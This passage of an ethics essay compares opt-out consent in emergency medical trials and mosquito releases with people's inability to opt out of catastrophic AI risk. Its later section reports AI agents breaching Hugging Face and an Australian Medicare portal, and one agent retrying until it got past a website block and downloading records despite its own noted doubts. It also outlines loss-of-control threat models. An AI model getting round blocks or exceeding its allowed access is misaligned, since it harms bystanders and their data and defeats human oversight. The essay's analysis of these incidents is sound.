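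Most investigators consult communities partly by survey. Feldman and colleagues collected the surveys that 27 trials had sent to the FDA, with answers from 42,448 people. Of these, 86.5% would accept the trial in their community, 73.0% would accept their own enrolment, and 58.4% approved of enrolment without consent in principle. The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough. The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to be enrolled. Men were 65.6% of the patients enrolled under the exception but 42.9% of those surveyed. At American sites, African Americans were 29.3% of enrolled patients whose race was recorded, but they were 16.7% of people surveyed in the country. Approval was lower in surveys that included more men or more African Americans, so the overall figures probably overstate approval among the people likely to be enrolled.

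The rule does not require investigators to let people refuse before an emergency. Some do anyway, usually by offering a bracelet that people can wear to show ambulance crews they have opted out.

### PolyHeme

PolyHeme was an oxygen-carrying fluid made from human haemoglobin that suited every blood type, so ambulances without blood could carry it. Moore, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*, tested it in 714 badly bleeding patients at 29 American trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave each patient either PolyHeme or salt solution at random. In hospital, the control patients received blood, while the others continued to receive PolyHeme instead, up to six units in the first 12 hours after injury. Hospital staff sought consent from patients or their representatives, but patients stayed in the trial unless someone formally withdrew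 them.

The ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected to the hospital stage in an open letter to ethics boards. Senator Grassley, who chaired the Finance Committee, sent the letter to the FDA and told officials to be ready to address it at a briefing (Grassley 2006). The ethicists supported emergency trials without consent and accepted the ambulance stage of this one. Ambulance crews had nothing better than salt solution, which cannot correct severe blood loss, so the available treatment was plainly unsatisfactory. Hospitals had blood, which carries risks, but the ethicists argued that if any imperfect treatment counts as "unsatisfactory", the exception to consent will cover almost everyone. They thought the exception should end as soon as suitable blood was available, and that staff should then need consent to withhold it.

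They also asked whom the 12-hour period was meant to help. Trauma patients at such hospitals usually arrive within an hour of injury, and the median journey in the trial took 26 minutes. A 12-hour wait for blood is more like the situation of a wounded soldier who cannot be evacuated. If the trial was designed with that situation in mind, civilians were bearing extra risk to benefit soldiers overseas rather than their own community.

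Investigators had answered similar criticism before the letter appeared. American Medical News (2004) quoted Mark Cichon, who helped run the trial at Loyola University Medical Center near Chicago, as saying that a patient's mental state might still make consent impossible in hospital. Northfield Laboratories, the manufacturer, replied that the FDA and 16 ethics boards had approved the protocol, though two other boards had not. Its chief executive also disagreed with the three ethicists when they wrote to him.

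Cichon was right that the patients could not consent, but that meets only one of the rule's conditions. It does not show that blood is an unsatisfactory treatment. The better argument for the hospital stage was that some doctors suspected stored blood of causing organ failure, and a direct comparison could help settle the question. Kipnis, King and Nelson accepted this argument but wanted the comparison done with patients who had consented, although that would have excluded many of the most badly injured. The boards' approval is weak support, because several other boards had refused for the reason the letter gave. The rule requires a sponsor to tell other boards promptly about such a refusal, but the three ethicists could not confirm that anyone had done so.

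Four of the 31 participating institutions had suspended recruitment by March 2006, but the trial reached its target that summer. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths at 30 days, but more adverse events with PolyHeme. They concluded that its benefits outweigh its risks when a patient needs blood and none is available. Patients had no access to blood in the ambulance, but they did once they reached the hospital.

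### Who knew, and who wore a bracelet?

Triner, Jacoby and colleagues (2008), in *Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research*, surveyed 497 patients and visitors in an emergency department in Albany, New York, about a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme then running there. Only 39 (8%) had heard of the trial, and 19 (4%) could name a risk or benefit. Most respondents were women and most had some college education, whereas 79% of the trial's patients were men. Awareness could therefore differ among the people most likely to be enrolled, although it did not vary with education, income or age.

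Press coverage hardly raised awareness. According to Relias Media's *ED patients unsure about waiving consent*, about half the respondents answered after widespread reports on the controversy, and awareness was still about 8%. Triner asked how most people could know to opt out of a study they had never heard of. He also dismissed an opt-in register for emergency trials, because so few people would sign up that investigators would enrol nobody. He is probably right, but this shows only that these trials depend on enrolling people who have not agreed, and it does not make the opt-out more useful to them.

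People could refuse the PolyHeme trial by wearing a bracelet that read "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". CBS News reported during the trial that only a few people had asked for one. In Richmond, Virginia, about 50 people opted out, according to VCU News (2006). Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* told people in Durham, North Carolina, to write to a doctor for a bracelet. Anyone in Richmond who opted out at the start had to wear the bracelet for almost two years, in case of an accident that would probably never happen. NUDGE patients only had to mail a form in a stamped envelope.

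Other trials had similarly few requests. *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013) reports that 50 people requested 60 bracelets at one site of a cardiac-arrest trial that ran from 2007 to 2009. Of the 46 who answered a survey, 70% agreed that emergency research is important, but 87% objected to any research without consent. Some worried that the trial would interfere with their wishes about dying, and others had misunderstood the protocol. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* reports that nobody opted out of a pilot trial of oestrogen for injured patients.

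These counts cannot measure how many people were unwilling. In the PAMPer survey, 8.6% of people said they would use a bracelet. In a region of a million people, about the size of Richmond's, that would be 86,000. Many people who say this would never order one, but if only one in a hundred did, there would be 860 wearers.

There seems to be no published case of a bracelet keeping a patient out of a trial, but this is little evidence about whether bracelets work, because wearers would rarely become eligible. University of Cincinnati's *UC Ends Enrollment for Blood Substitute Trial* (2006) reports that seven patients enrolled locally, in an area with about two million people. If 50 residents wore bracelets there, as in Richmond, and were as likely as anyone else to be severely injured, the chance that any of seven eligible patients would be a wearer is about one in 6,000. Cardiac arrests outside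 hospital are much more common, affecting roughly one American in a thousand each year, but the expected number among 50 wearers over the 22 months of the cardiac-arrest trial is still only about 0.09.

Hospitals don't all promise the same protection. OHSU's *Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium (ROC) Opt-Out*, a notice from Oregon's university hospital, told residents that local paramedics were trained to look for a steel bracelet engraved "NO STUDY" and would not enrol anyone wearing it. UAB, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, warns that a patient may not have her bracelet on when staff treat her and that they might still enrol her, in which case they would destroy her data. For one of its trauma trials, however, UAB says that it would remove her if she wished but that the FDA requires it to keep the data already collected. So if staff mistakenly enrol someone who refused in advance,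 whether they destroy her data could depend on the trial.

Investigators have since become better at publicizing these trials. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two common sedatives for critically ill patients who needed a breathing tube. The six hospitals bought social-media advertisements explaining that patients could be enrolled without consent and how to get an opt-out bracelet. The advertisements cost $8,291 in total and had 1.2 million views. Staff also surveyed 789 people in waiting rooms, and 92% agreed with enrolment without consent or did not mind it.

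Views don't measure awareness, though. At the five hospitals that counted clicks, about 758,000 views produced about 10,500 clicks, or 1.4%, and one hospital accounted for most of them. The advertisements ran for between eight days and two months, while the trial enrolled patients from April 2022 to August 2025. Someone who moved to Denver in the last year of enrollment would have had to find out some other way. Lewis and colleagues do not report how many people requested bracelets, so we cannot tell whether the better publicity led to more refusals.

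### When the trial is in the air

Wolbachia is a bacterium that makes *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes less able to transmit dengue. Researchers release mosquitoes that carry it, and these breed with the local ones until the bacterium has spread through the population. The first Australian releases were in 2011 in Gordonvale and Yorkeys Knob, two communities in the Cairns area of Queensland.

The team had spent two years consulting residents. According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, the team asked them how they wanted to be involved and what they thought should count as consent. Residents were receptive but wanted assurance that the bacterium would not harm people or the environment. *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns* reports that their answers helped persuade the team to ask every household for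 written consent. One member could sign for the whole household, so a husband could apparently give consent despite his wife's doubts.

In *Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, staff asked residents for permission either to release adult mosquitoes from the footpath near their house or to leave a container of eggs in a shady spot on the property. A small number refused, and staff left their homes out, but mosquitoes that hatched next door could still reach them. Changing their minds later would have made little difference, because the method works only if the new mosquitoes establish themselves and stay. A resident who wanted no exposure would have had to move, which is not easy, as Hume argued about the poor labourer.

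Households that agreed therefore helped to expose neighbours who had refused, and refusing did little to protect a household. The signed forms were valid consent to the use of each garden, so they could not be consent to the release as a whole.

In Singapore, researchers releasing male mosquitoes with the bacterium did not offer exemptions. *A Household-Based Survey to Understand Factors Influencing Awareness, Attitudes and Knowledge* explains that the scale of the project and the behaviour of mosquitoes made exemptions unfeasible. The researchers relied on surveys. More than 70% of the households interviewed in late 2016 had heard of the project, and more than 90% had no concerns. Unlike these households, people in Albany could have avoided their trial by wearing a bracelet, but hardly anyone there knew about it.

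### How researchers sought a community's agreement

In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, about 9,000 people lived in the areas of the early mosquito releases. According to *Stable establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti populations in Yogyakarta, Indonesia*, project staff attended 296 community meetings between January 2012 and June 2013, opened a field office at each site, and set up a system for answering residents' questions and concerns. Reference groups drawn from each village's representative council oversaw the work. With roughly one meeting for every 30 residents, the project had much more contact with the public than any emergency trial did. But the stated aim was "to obtain continuous community support", and residents at meetings held for that purpose may find it easier to ask a question than to say no.

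Teams elsewhere tried to measure agreement.

| Place | Whom researchers asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Vinh Luong, Vietnam | 370 households | 100% |
| Tubiacanga, Brazil | 268 households | 87.7% |
| Medellín, Colombia | 336 respondents | 87% |
| Bello, Colombia | 336 respondents | 80% |

The Vietnamese result is the least convincing. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that all 370 household heads in a sample signed a consent form for releases in their community, and that all 828 people at ten public meetings approved. The local authority then gave final permission. A thousand people who feel free to object rarely all agree, so the figures may partly reflect politeness or pressure. It is also unclear how the sampled household heads could consent for people nobody asked.

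The Brazilian figures are more believable. *Matching the genetics of released and local Aedes aegypti populations* reports a survey of 268 households, 38.8% of the houses in Tubiacanga, a neighbourhood of Rio de Janeiro. Of these, 20 opposed the release and 13 gave no answer. If the other households held similar views, about 50 of some 690 opposed the release and got the mosquitoes anyway. A second survey, before a further release, found more than 90% in favour. In Bello, *Large-scale releases and establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that 4% were unsure, which leaves up to 16% who did not accept the plan.

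Surveys like these are useful evidence that a release is not being forced on a hostile neighbourhood. They would give residents a better way to refuse if the researchers announced in advance what result would stop the release. Otherwise a resident who answers no cannot tell whether her answer will affect the decision. The American exception has the same gap, because an ethics board can approve a trial after hearing almost any level of opposition.

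### How much risk does refusing remove?

To compare these cases with the trials in hospitals, it helps to ask how much of the added risk a person can get rid of by refusing:

share of risk removed = (risk if you stay − risk if you refuse) ÷ risk if you stay

Here "risk" means the extra chance of serious harm from the trial, assuming the treatment or release turns out to be harmful. Investigators in equipoise do not expect such harm, but a person who refuses wants protection from it. The measure does not apply if there is no added risk to remove. All the numbers in the table are invented, and each row covers 10,000 people in the position described.

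| Position | Extra cases of harm if they stay | If they refuse | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents refuse a feeding trial before randomisation | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Family refuses halfway through treatment under deferred consent | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Badly injured patient is someone who ordered a bracelet | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Household refuses a container of mosquito eggs | 1 | 0.95 | 5% |

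The feeding trial is the simplest case, because a baby whose parents refuse goes back to the unit's usual routine. The second row assumes harm builds up evenly during treatment. If four-fifths of it happened in the first half, refusing at the midpoint would remove only 20%, and refusing after treatment ended would remove nothing. The third row assumes the bracelet is on the patient's wrist and the crew notices it four times out of five. In the last row, nearly all the mosquitoes come from other people's gardens.

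In the PolyHeme trial, by contrast, if harm had built up evenly over the 12 hours, a family who refused on arrival at the hospital, after a 26-minute journey, would have spared the patient about 96% of the risk. The real share was probably lower, because patients need the most fluid early on, when they are bleeding fastest. Still, a refusal could have done the most good in the hospital, where Kipnis, King and Nelson wanted staff to ask for consent.

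The 80% for the bracelet applies only to people who have one. If 8% of unwilling residents have heard of the trial, as in Albany, and a quarter of those order a bracelet and keep wearing it, bracelets remove 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 1.6%, of the risk across all unwilling residents. Better publicity could raise that figure to 14% if 70% knew of the trial, as in Singapore. For mosquitoes, publicity would make little difference, because even a fully informed household can remove only 5% of the risk.

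The measure leaves out the size of the risk. Most people would rather keep 95% of a one-in-10,000 risk than half of a one-in-100 risk, so a release that nobody can avoid may be easier to justify than an emergency trial with a working opt-out. The measure also leaves out benefits. A household that turns away the container still gets whatever protection from dengue the release provides, while a patient whose bracelet works gives up the chance that the new treatment would save her. Some people also refuse for reasons unrelated to risk. Most of those who ordered bracelets for the cardiac-arrest trial objected to research without consent in itself, so a working bracelet would have given them what they wanted even if the treatment was harmless.

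## Can one person opt out of catastrophic AI risk?

A person can refuse AI in several ways, but none does much to protect her from a catastrophe. A household that turned away the container of mosquito eggs still lived among the mosquitoes, and someone who avoids AI products still lives among the companies and governments that use them. Both face ambient exposure, meaning exposure that reaches people because of where or when they live, whatever they choose. Neither has an exit, meaning a way to end their exposure without an unreasonable burden.

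### What could happen, and how likely experts think it is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official account of catastrophic AI risk. More than 100 experts advised on it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. The report also covers AI that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which could cause a disaster even if the AI did exactly what its user wanted. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that loss of control or AI-assisted weapons kill a large part of humanity,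 or that people permanently lose control of their future.

Some experts think human extinction from AI is plausible. Others think it implausible, because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is very pessimistic. A University of Louisville *Q&A* reports his view that nobody can control a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, and that it would probably do immense harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

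A person can find out whether she can opt out without settling how likely catastrophe is. If refusing removes a thousandth of her risk, that fraction is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in 10,000.

### Four ways to refuse

The most obvious way to opt out is to not use AI products. This works well against the risks of personal use, such as bad advice or dependence on a chatbot companion. It has become harder because AI is spreading at work. According to Bengio and colleagues, 30% of American workers used it at the end of 2024 and 46% did about six months later. Some of them presumably had little choice.

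One person who stops using AI does almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, so if the danger shrank in proportion to the number of users, one person who stopped would remove about one 700-millionth of it. That assumption is very generous, because developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and one lost customer will not change those plans.

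The case for her refusal is slightly stronger if she counts everyone's risk. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and on the same generous assumption she would avert about a ninth of one death. That may be a decent reason to abstain, much as a tiny chance of deciding an election can be a reason to vote. But abstaining for this reason contributes to other people's safety and leaves her own risk virtually unchanged.

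People can also keep their data out of AI training. European copyright law lets authors reserve work they publish online from commercial data mining, and ChatGPT's individual users can turn off training on their conversations. The Turkish newspaper report *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (Sözcü) says that if a user who has turned training off rates an answer as good or bad, that conversation is still added to the training data.

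The same report describes how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, copied 53 images from OpenAI's training material to outside hosting sites. ChatGPT users had uploaded the images, but OpenAI could not notify them because it had removed the details linking the images to their accounts. If a user had opted out and had not rated the conversation, their images would not have been copied.

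A person who kept her writing out of AI training data would be no safer from a catastrophe. If she had written a million words of a ten-trillion-word training set, withholding them would remove one ten-millionth of the text, and the system would probably learn the same things from other people's writing. A virologist might make more difference by keeping unpublished laboratory methods private, but few people know anything that dangerous.

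Someone who doesn't want software to decide about her can sometimes ask for a person instead. European data-protection law generally forbids organisations to leave decisions with legal or similarly serious effects wholly to software, and where it makes an exception, she can often still ask for a human to step in. This protects her from some errors about a loan or a job, but less than it seems to, because the human may rely on the software. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Loss of control depends more on whether AI systems run power grids, financial systems and cloud computing, and nobody asks bank customers whether they should.

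Of the four refusals, only moving elsewhere might noticeably reduce the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10% of people use AI, compared with more than half in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Someone who moved to a low-use country would face fewer automated decisions. Low AI use would not protect them from an engineered disease, but remoteness might. Suppose a tenth of the total risk comes from disasters that would spare some remote places, and that living in such a place halves the danger from those disasters. Moving there would then remove 5% of the total risk, as much as refusing the mosquito eggs did in the earlier example. The person would have to move before a disaster began and stay for good, in a place that could manage without much trade. Like Hume's poor labourer, most people alive now could not do this.

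In the table, the middle column is invented, and the last one follows from the suppositions above.

| Refusal | Smaller risk it addresses | Share of that risk removed | Share of catastrophic risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using AI products | Harm from one's own use | 95% | 0.0000001% |
| Reserving data from training | Private material leaking out of training data | 80% | 0.00001% |
| Asking for a human decision | A wrong automated decision | 50% | None |
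| Moving to a remote place | Automated decisions by employers and officials | 50% | 5% at most |

### Exposure without use

A breach in 2026 showed that people and organisations can be exposed to AI systems they do not use. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent breaking into its systems and did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later attributed the breach to a cybersecurity evaluation in which models with reduced safeguards had reached other organisations' systems.

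The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

Australia's Medicare is a better example of a bystander than Hugging Face, which is an AI company. Medicare is the country's universal health insurance programme, and Australians belong to it whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the public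 uses to report security problems, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | First warning signs in late May; named its models on 21 July | By 12 August |
| The organisation knew | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September |
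| The public knew | 16 July, and the source on 21 July | 24 September |

Australians therefore learned of the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI told reporters that its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and the government began its own investigation. Even if OpenAI is right and no patient lost any privacy, the breach shows that declining to use a company's product does not keep its agents away from the institutions a person depends on.

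More cases came out over the following months:

- On 28 July, OpenAI said the agent behind the Hugging Face attack had also got into accounts on four other services, which it did not name, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports. Customers of those services could not tell whether they were affected.
- By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It expected its review to take months.
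- In October, it published four more cases from June. In one, an agent had made a purchase with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI found that case only in September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report.
- On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports his allegation that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks.
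- In December, an autonomous AI agent tried to obtain login credentials from the AI search company Perplexity, which blocked it, and related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

None of these events was a catastrophe. Bonta calls the 80 cases a "loss of control", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that phrase for situations in which people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. OpenAI did stop its agents. The cases matter here because they happened to people who had no say in them. They also came only months after Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require.

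### Could an opt-out be made to work?

An opt-out trial needs notice, a means to object and a refusal that works. AI development comes closest to meeting the first requirement. Governments have sponsored a public assessment of the risk, and newspapers have covered it heavily. A diligent reader could know more about it than most NUDGE patients knew about the trial's text messages.

But this is general notice, like the posters in the Yorkshire surgeries, and many people will not have seen it. It also doesn't name a system or a date by which to object. News of specific incidents has come afterwards, often late. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against misbehaving AI agents, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure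 etiquette look like?*, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figure may well be too low, since it leaves out undisclosed incidents.

People mostly have no means to object. NUDGE patients had a form and a stamped envelope, but an Australian who wants to keep OpenAI's agents out of Medicare's computers has nothing comparable. She can vote, write to her representative or join a protest, but these are ways to seek a decision for everybody, not an exemption for herself. Under Simmons's conditions, her silence therefore doesn't show that she agrees.

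Organisations have something like an opt-out bracelet, because a website can block unwanted visitors, but the block can be bypassed. In one of the June cases, a government website blocked a request from an OpenAI agent looking for data on hospital beds. The agent kept trying until it got around the block, then downloaded 24 years of records. Financiarul reports that the agent wrote doubts about the ethics of its actions at several points in its notes, but carried on. A paramedic who enrolled a patient after reading "NO STUDY" on their wrist would at least have broken a rule that the hospital had trained her to follow.

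Better rules could fix that problem. Developers could agree to treat every block as final and keep a public list of systems that their agents must never touch. The list would protect hospitals and pension offices, and through them the people whose records they hold. It would not help someone who wants to opt out of catastrophe, because no developer could honour her request. A paramedic can pass over a patient who has opted out of a trial, but an engineered virus or a power cut lasting months would reach the objector along with her neighbours.

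### Could people consent afterwards?

Deferred consent allows researchers to enroll people before asking them, but its justification in medicine does not carry over to AI. Doctors can justify it when a patient cannot decide and her treatment cannot wait. Most people exposed to AI are able to answer if asked. Developers claim urgency because each fears that a competitor will get there first, but that urgency is not a need of the people exposed. An ethics committee would not accept competition between hospitals as a reason to skip prior consent.

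In Europe, an investigator who enrolls a patient in an emergency trial before obtaining consent must also certify that they know of no earlier objection by the patient. Yampolskiy has objected publicly many times. An emergency trial would have to exclude someone who had objected to it, but AI developers cannot exclude him from catastrophic risk.

Deferred consent also requires that a later refusal can still stop something. With AI, it could. After each new system, a developer could ask people whether it should build the next one, and a refusal could prevent the risk not yet taken, much as a family's refusal on the second day of UK-ROX ended the trial treatment. The earlier exposure would remain, and some of it might be permanent. Bengio and colleagues point out that once developers release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, they cannot recall it. A refusal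 after such a release would be too late, as it would be for a resident who objected after the mosquitoes had bred.

Deferred consent also requires someone to be alive to answer, and after an extinction nobody would be. After a lesser catastrophe, the survivors would answer for the dead, as in the INCEPTION survey, in which most of the enrolled patients had died before anyone could ask them.

Even if nothing goes wrong, the answers would be of little use as evidence about the risk. Suppose 90% of people approve of each new generation of AI whenever it turns out well. Every survey will then find 90% approval, whether each generation had a 5% or a 50% chance of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to conduct a survey after a bad result. A good result can also raise approval, as it did among PAMPer respondents when they heard that plasma had saved lives. People could only be asked about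 an extinction risk after a good result.

### Is AI development an experiment on everyone?

Yampolskiy describes the race to build superintelligence as an experiment on eight billion people, and argues that they have not consented and cannot. In his view, consent requires understanding, and even the programmers cannot predict how such a system will behave, so nobody could explain to the public what they would be agreeing to. He concludes that development should slow down or stop until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe.

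*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related complaint about systems already in use, such as biometric and payment systems that companies have tested in refugee camps without the institutional checks that protect patients in medical research. Those cases are easier to fix than Yampolskiy's because an ethics committee could require the companies to offer refugees another way to collect food, which would let them refuse to use the system.

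Strictly speaking, "experiment" is not quite the right word. American rules count someone as a research subject, roughly, only if investigators gather information or samples from her or use her identifiable private records. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was studying its models, and Hugging Face's staff were bystanders. Research rules include little about asking bystanders for consent, and a resident who opposed the mosquitoes was in much the same position. But the reason for requiring consent may still apply, because Weijer and colleagues' objection to exposing people to risk for an aim they have not adopted does not depend on anyone collecting data.

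Yampolskiy's claim that consent is impossible goes too far. People join early drug trials knowing that nobody can predict the effects, and their consent is valid if they understand this uncertainty. A person could likewise accept an unknown risk of death for herself, but not for her neighbour, just as the households that signed up for mosquitoes could not consent for the rest of their street. Accepting the risk also exposes people who refuse it, and this problem would remain even if the developers understood their systems perfectly.

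The argument has some support from equipoise. Experts honestly disagree about whether a catastrophe is plausible, which might resemble the disagreement that justifies a medical trial. But clinical equipoise also requires a trial whose results could settle the disagreement. Carrying on until a catastrophe either happens or does not would settle it only by running the full risk.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, directs his criticism at governments. In Fortune (2026), he says that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is a total dereliction of duty. In Fortune (2023), he asked an audience whether they would board a plane that nobody had ever tested. His comparison is more an argument for regulation than for individual consent, because passengers rely on a regulator to check the plane and do not approve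 the design of each bolt. Someone persuaded by Russell would want an authority with the power to ground the plane, which would help her more than a consent form.

### People already live with risks they cannot refuse

Defenders of AI development can reply that societies already allow aeroplanes, polluting factories and nuclear power stations to put people at risk without asking each of them. Few people think that every flight wrongs everyone beneath it. If each person could veto every risk that others impose on them, any pedestrian could stop cars from driving past.

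This reply is right that imposing a risk isn't wrong merely because people can't escape it, but most of these risks do allow a partial exit. Moving away from a busy road or a power station removes much of the danger, though poorer people often can't afford to move. Regulators also measure the risks from aviation and pollution, set limits, and can tighten them after an accident, and victims can sue. Anyone who uses this reply to defend AI therefore has to show that AI meets similar standards, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to compensate or to improve the rules. Nuclear war is the closest comparison, because one person can do very little to escape it, but people who cite nuclear weapons seldom present them as a model of how to treat the public.

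Another reply is that exposure to a risk is not yet harm. If no catastrophe happens, the people who might have died have lost nothing. This is correct about harm, and it explains why the Medicare breach seems less serious than a theft of patient records would have been. But the earlier trials show that people can have a complaint without being harmed. Anna could have got the same fluid whichever hospital she reached, and a critic of opt-out would still say that somebody took a decision away from her. The same applies to Russell's roulette. If a man holds a revolver to a stranger's head, pulls the trigger and hears a click, he has not physically injured her, but she has every right to be furious.

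Her complaint weakens as the risk shrinks. If the revolver had a billion chambers, her complaint would be closer to a pedestrian's complaint about traffic. The reply is therefore strong for those who think catastrophe is extremely unlikely and weak for those who put its probability at several per cent, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Waiting to see who is right is not a neutral way to settle that disagreement, because if catastrophe happens, the people with a good complaint might not be alive to make it.

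### People who may gain as well as lose

The people exposed to AI's risks may also benefit from it. Bengio and colleagues report useful applications in healthcare, research and education, and a new drug developed with AI would help patients who have never used a chatbot. Even Yampolskiy, quoted in Newsweek, calls the benefits immense, though he thinks the risks outweigh them. European rules on emergency trials also require a possible benefit to the patient.

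The benefits will not be spread evenly, though. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. A farmer in a country where hardly anyone uses AI would bear the same risk of extinction as an engineer in Singapore, for perhaps half the gain. Benefiting from AI also doesn't mean that a person has consented to its risks, just as a good outcome in PAMPer didn't show that the patients had agreed to take part.

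People would also weigh the same benefits differently. Consider a woman of 60 with an incurable cancer and two years to live, and a healthy child with 75 years ahead of him. If developing AI quickly carries a 5% chance of killing everyone soon, that risk shortens the woman's expected life by about five weeks and the child's by nearly four years. If fast development also gives the woman a one-in-ten chance of a cure and 20 more years, she gains about two years on average. The child, who could benefit from the same cure if it came a decade later, might gain a few months. These figures are invented, and the woman may care more about her grandchildren's years than her own. But if each counts only their own years, she has good reason to accept fast development and he has good reason to refuse it. In a medical trial, she could enrol and he could stay out, but with AI they both get whatever level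 of risk the developers choose.

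## Could a collective decision replace individual refusal of AI risk?

A household in Yogyakarta could not keep the released mosquitoes out, but a village council could have kept them out for everyone by refusing the release. That would have been a collective exit, a decision by a group or its representatives that ends the exposure of all its members. A developer, a legislature, a pair of governments or an electorate could in principle make such a decision about AI. Some developers and governments took small steps in that direction in 2026, mostly without asking the people exposed.

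### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit and voice*, the economist Albert Hirschman (2008) describes two things a dissatisfied customer, worker or citizen can do. Exit means withdrawing from the relationship, and voice means trying to improve it through communication. His model of exit is the market, where a shopper who dislikes one brand buys another. Politics depends more on voice. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes passages in which Hirschman writes that voice ranges "from faint grumbling to violent protest", and that it is usually the only option for members of institutions from the state to the family.

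A patient who returns an opt-out form uses exit, which takes effect even if nobody listens. Residents who answer a survey before an emergency trial use voice, and their answers affect the trial only if someone with power acts on them.

Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription has exited in Hirschman's sense, because she is no longer a customer, but she is still exposed to whatever the company builds. Her leaving may still influence the company. According to a summary of Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, departures can push a group to change, and being unable to either leave or speak is a sign of oppression. An American who fears AI can at least write to her senator, but a farmer in Malawi has no vote in the countries where the leading developers work, so he has almost no way to leave or be heard.

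### Experiments on a whole society

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, has tried to say what should replace individual consent when a technology affects everybody. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, because some of its effects will appear only once it is in use.

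Van de Poel doubts that informed consent can govern such experiments. Developers often cannot identify everyone affected, and may not know the risks they would have to disclose. Asking everyone would also give each person a veto, however large the benefits, an objection he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Two engineering ethicists, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, proposed letting a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel points out that if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still consent.

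He offers 16 conditions instead, adapted from the codes that govern medical research. Those that bear most on a collective decision are:

- The people running the experiment can stop or change it, and are willing to.
- They scale it up gradually and avoid becoming locked into the technology.
- Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
- The people exposed know about it, can influence how it runs and when it stops, and can withdraw.
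- Its hazards and benefits fall fairly, and any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

These are obligations that weightier moral reasons can override, and he does not want anyone to treat them as a checklist.

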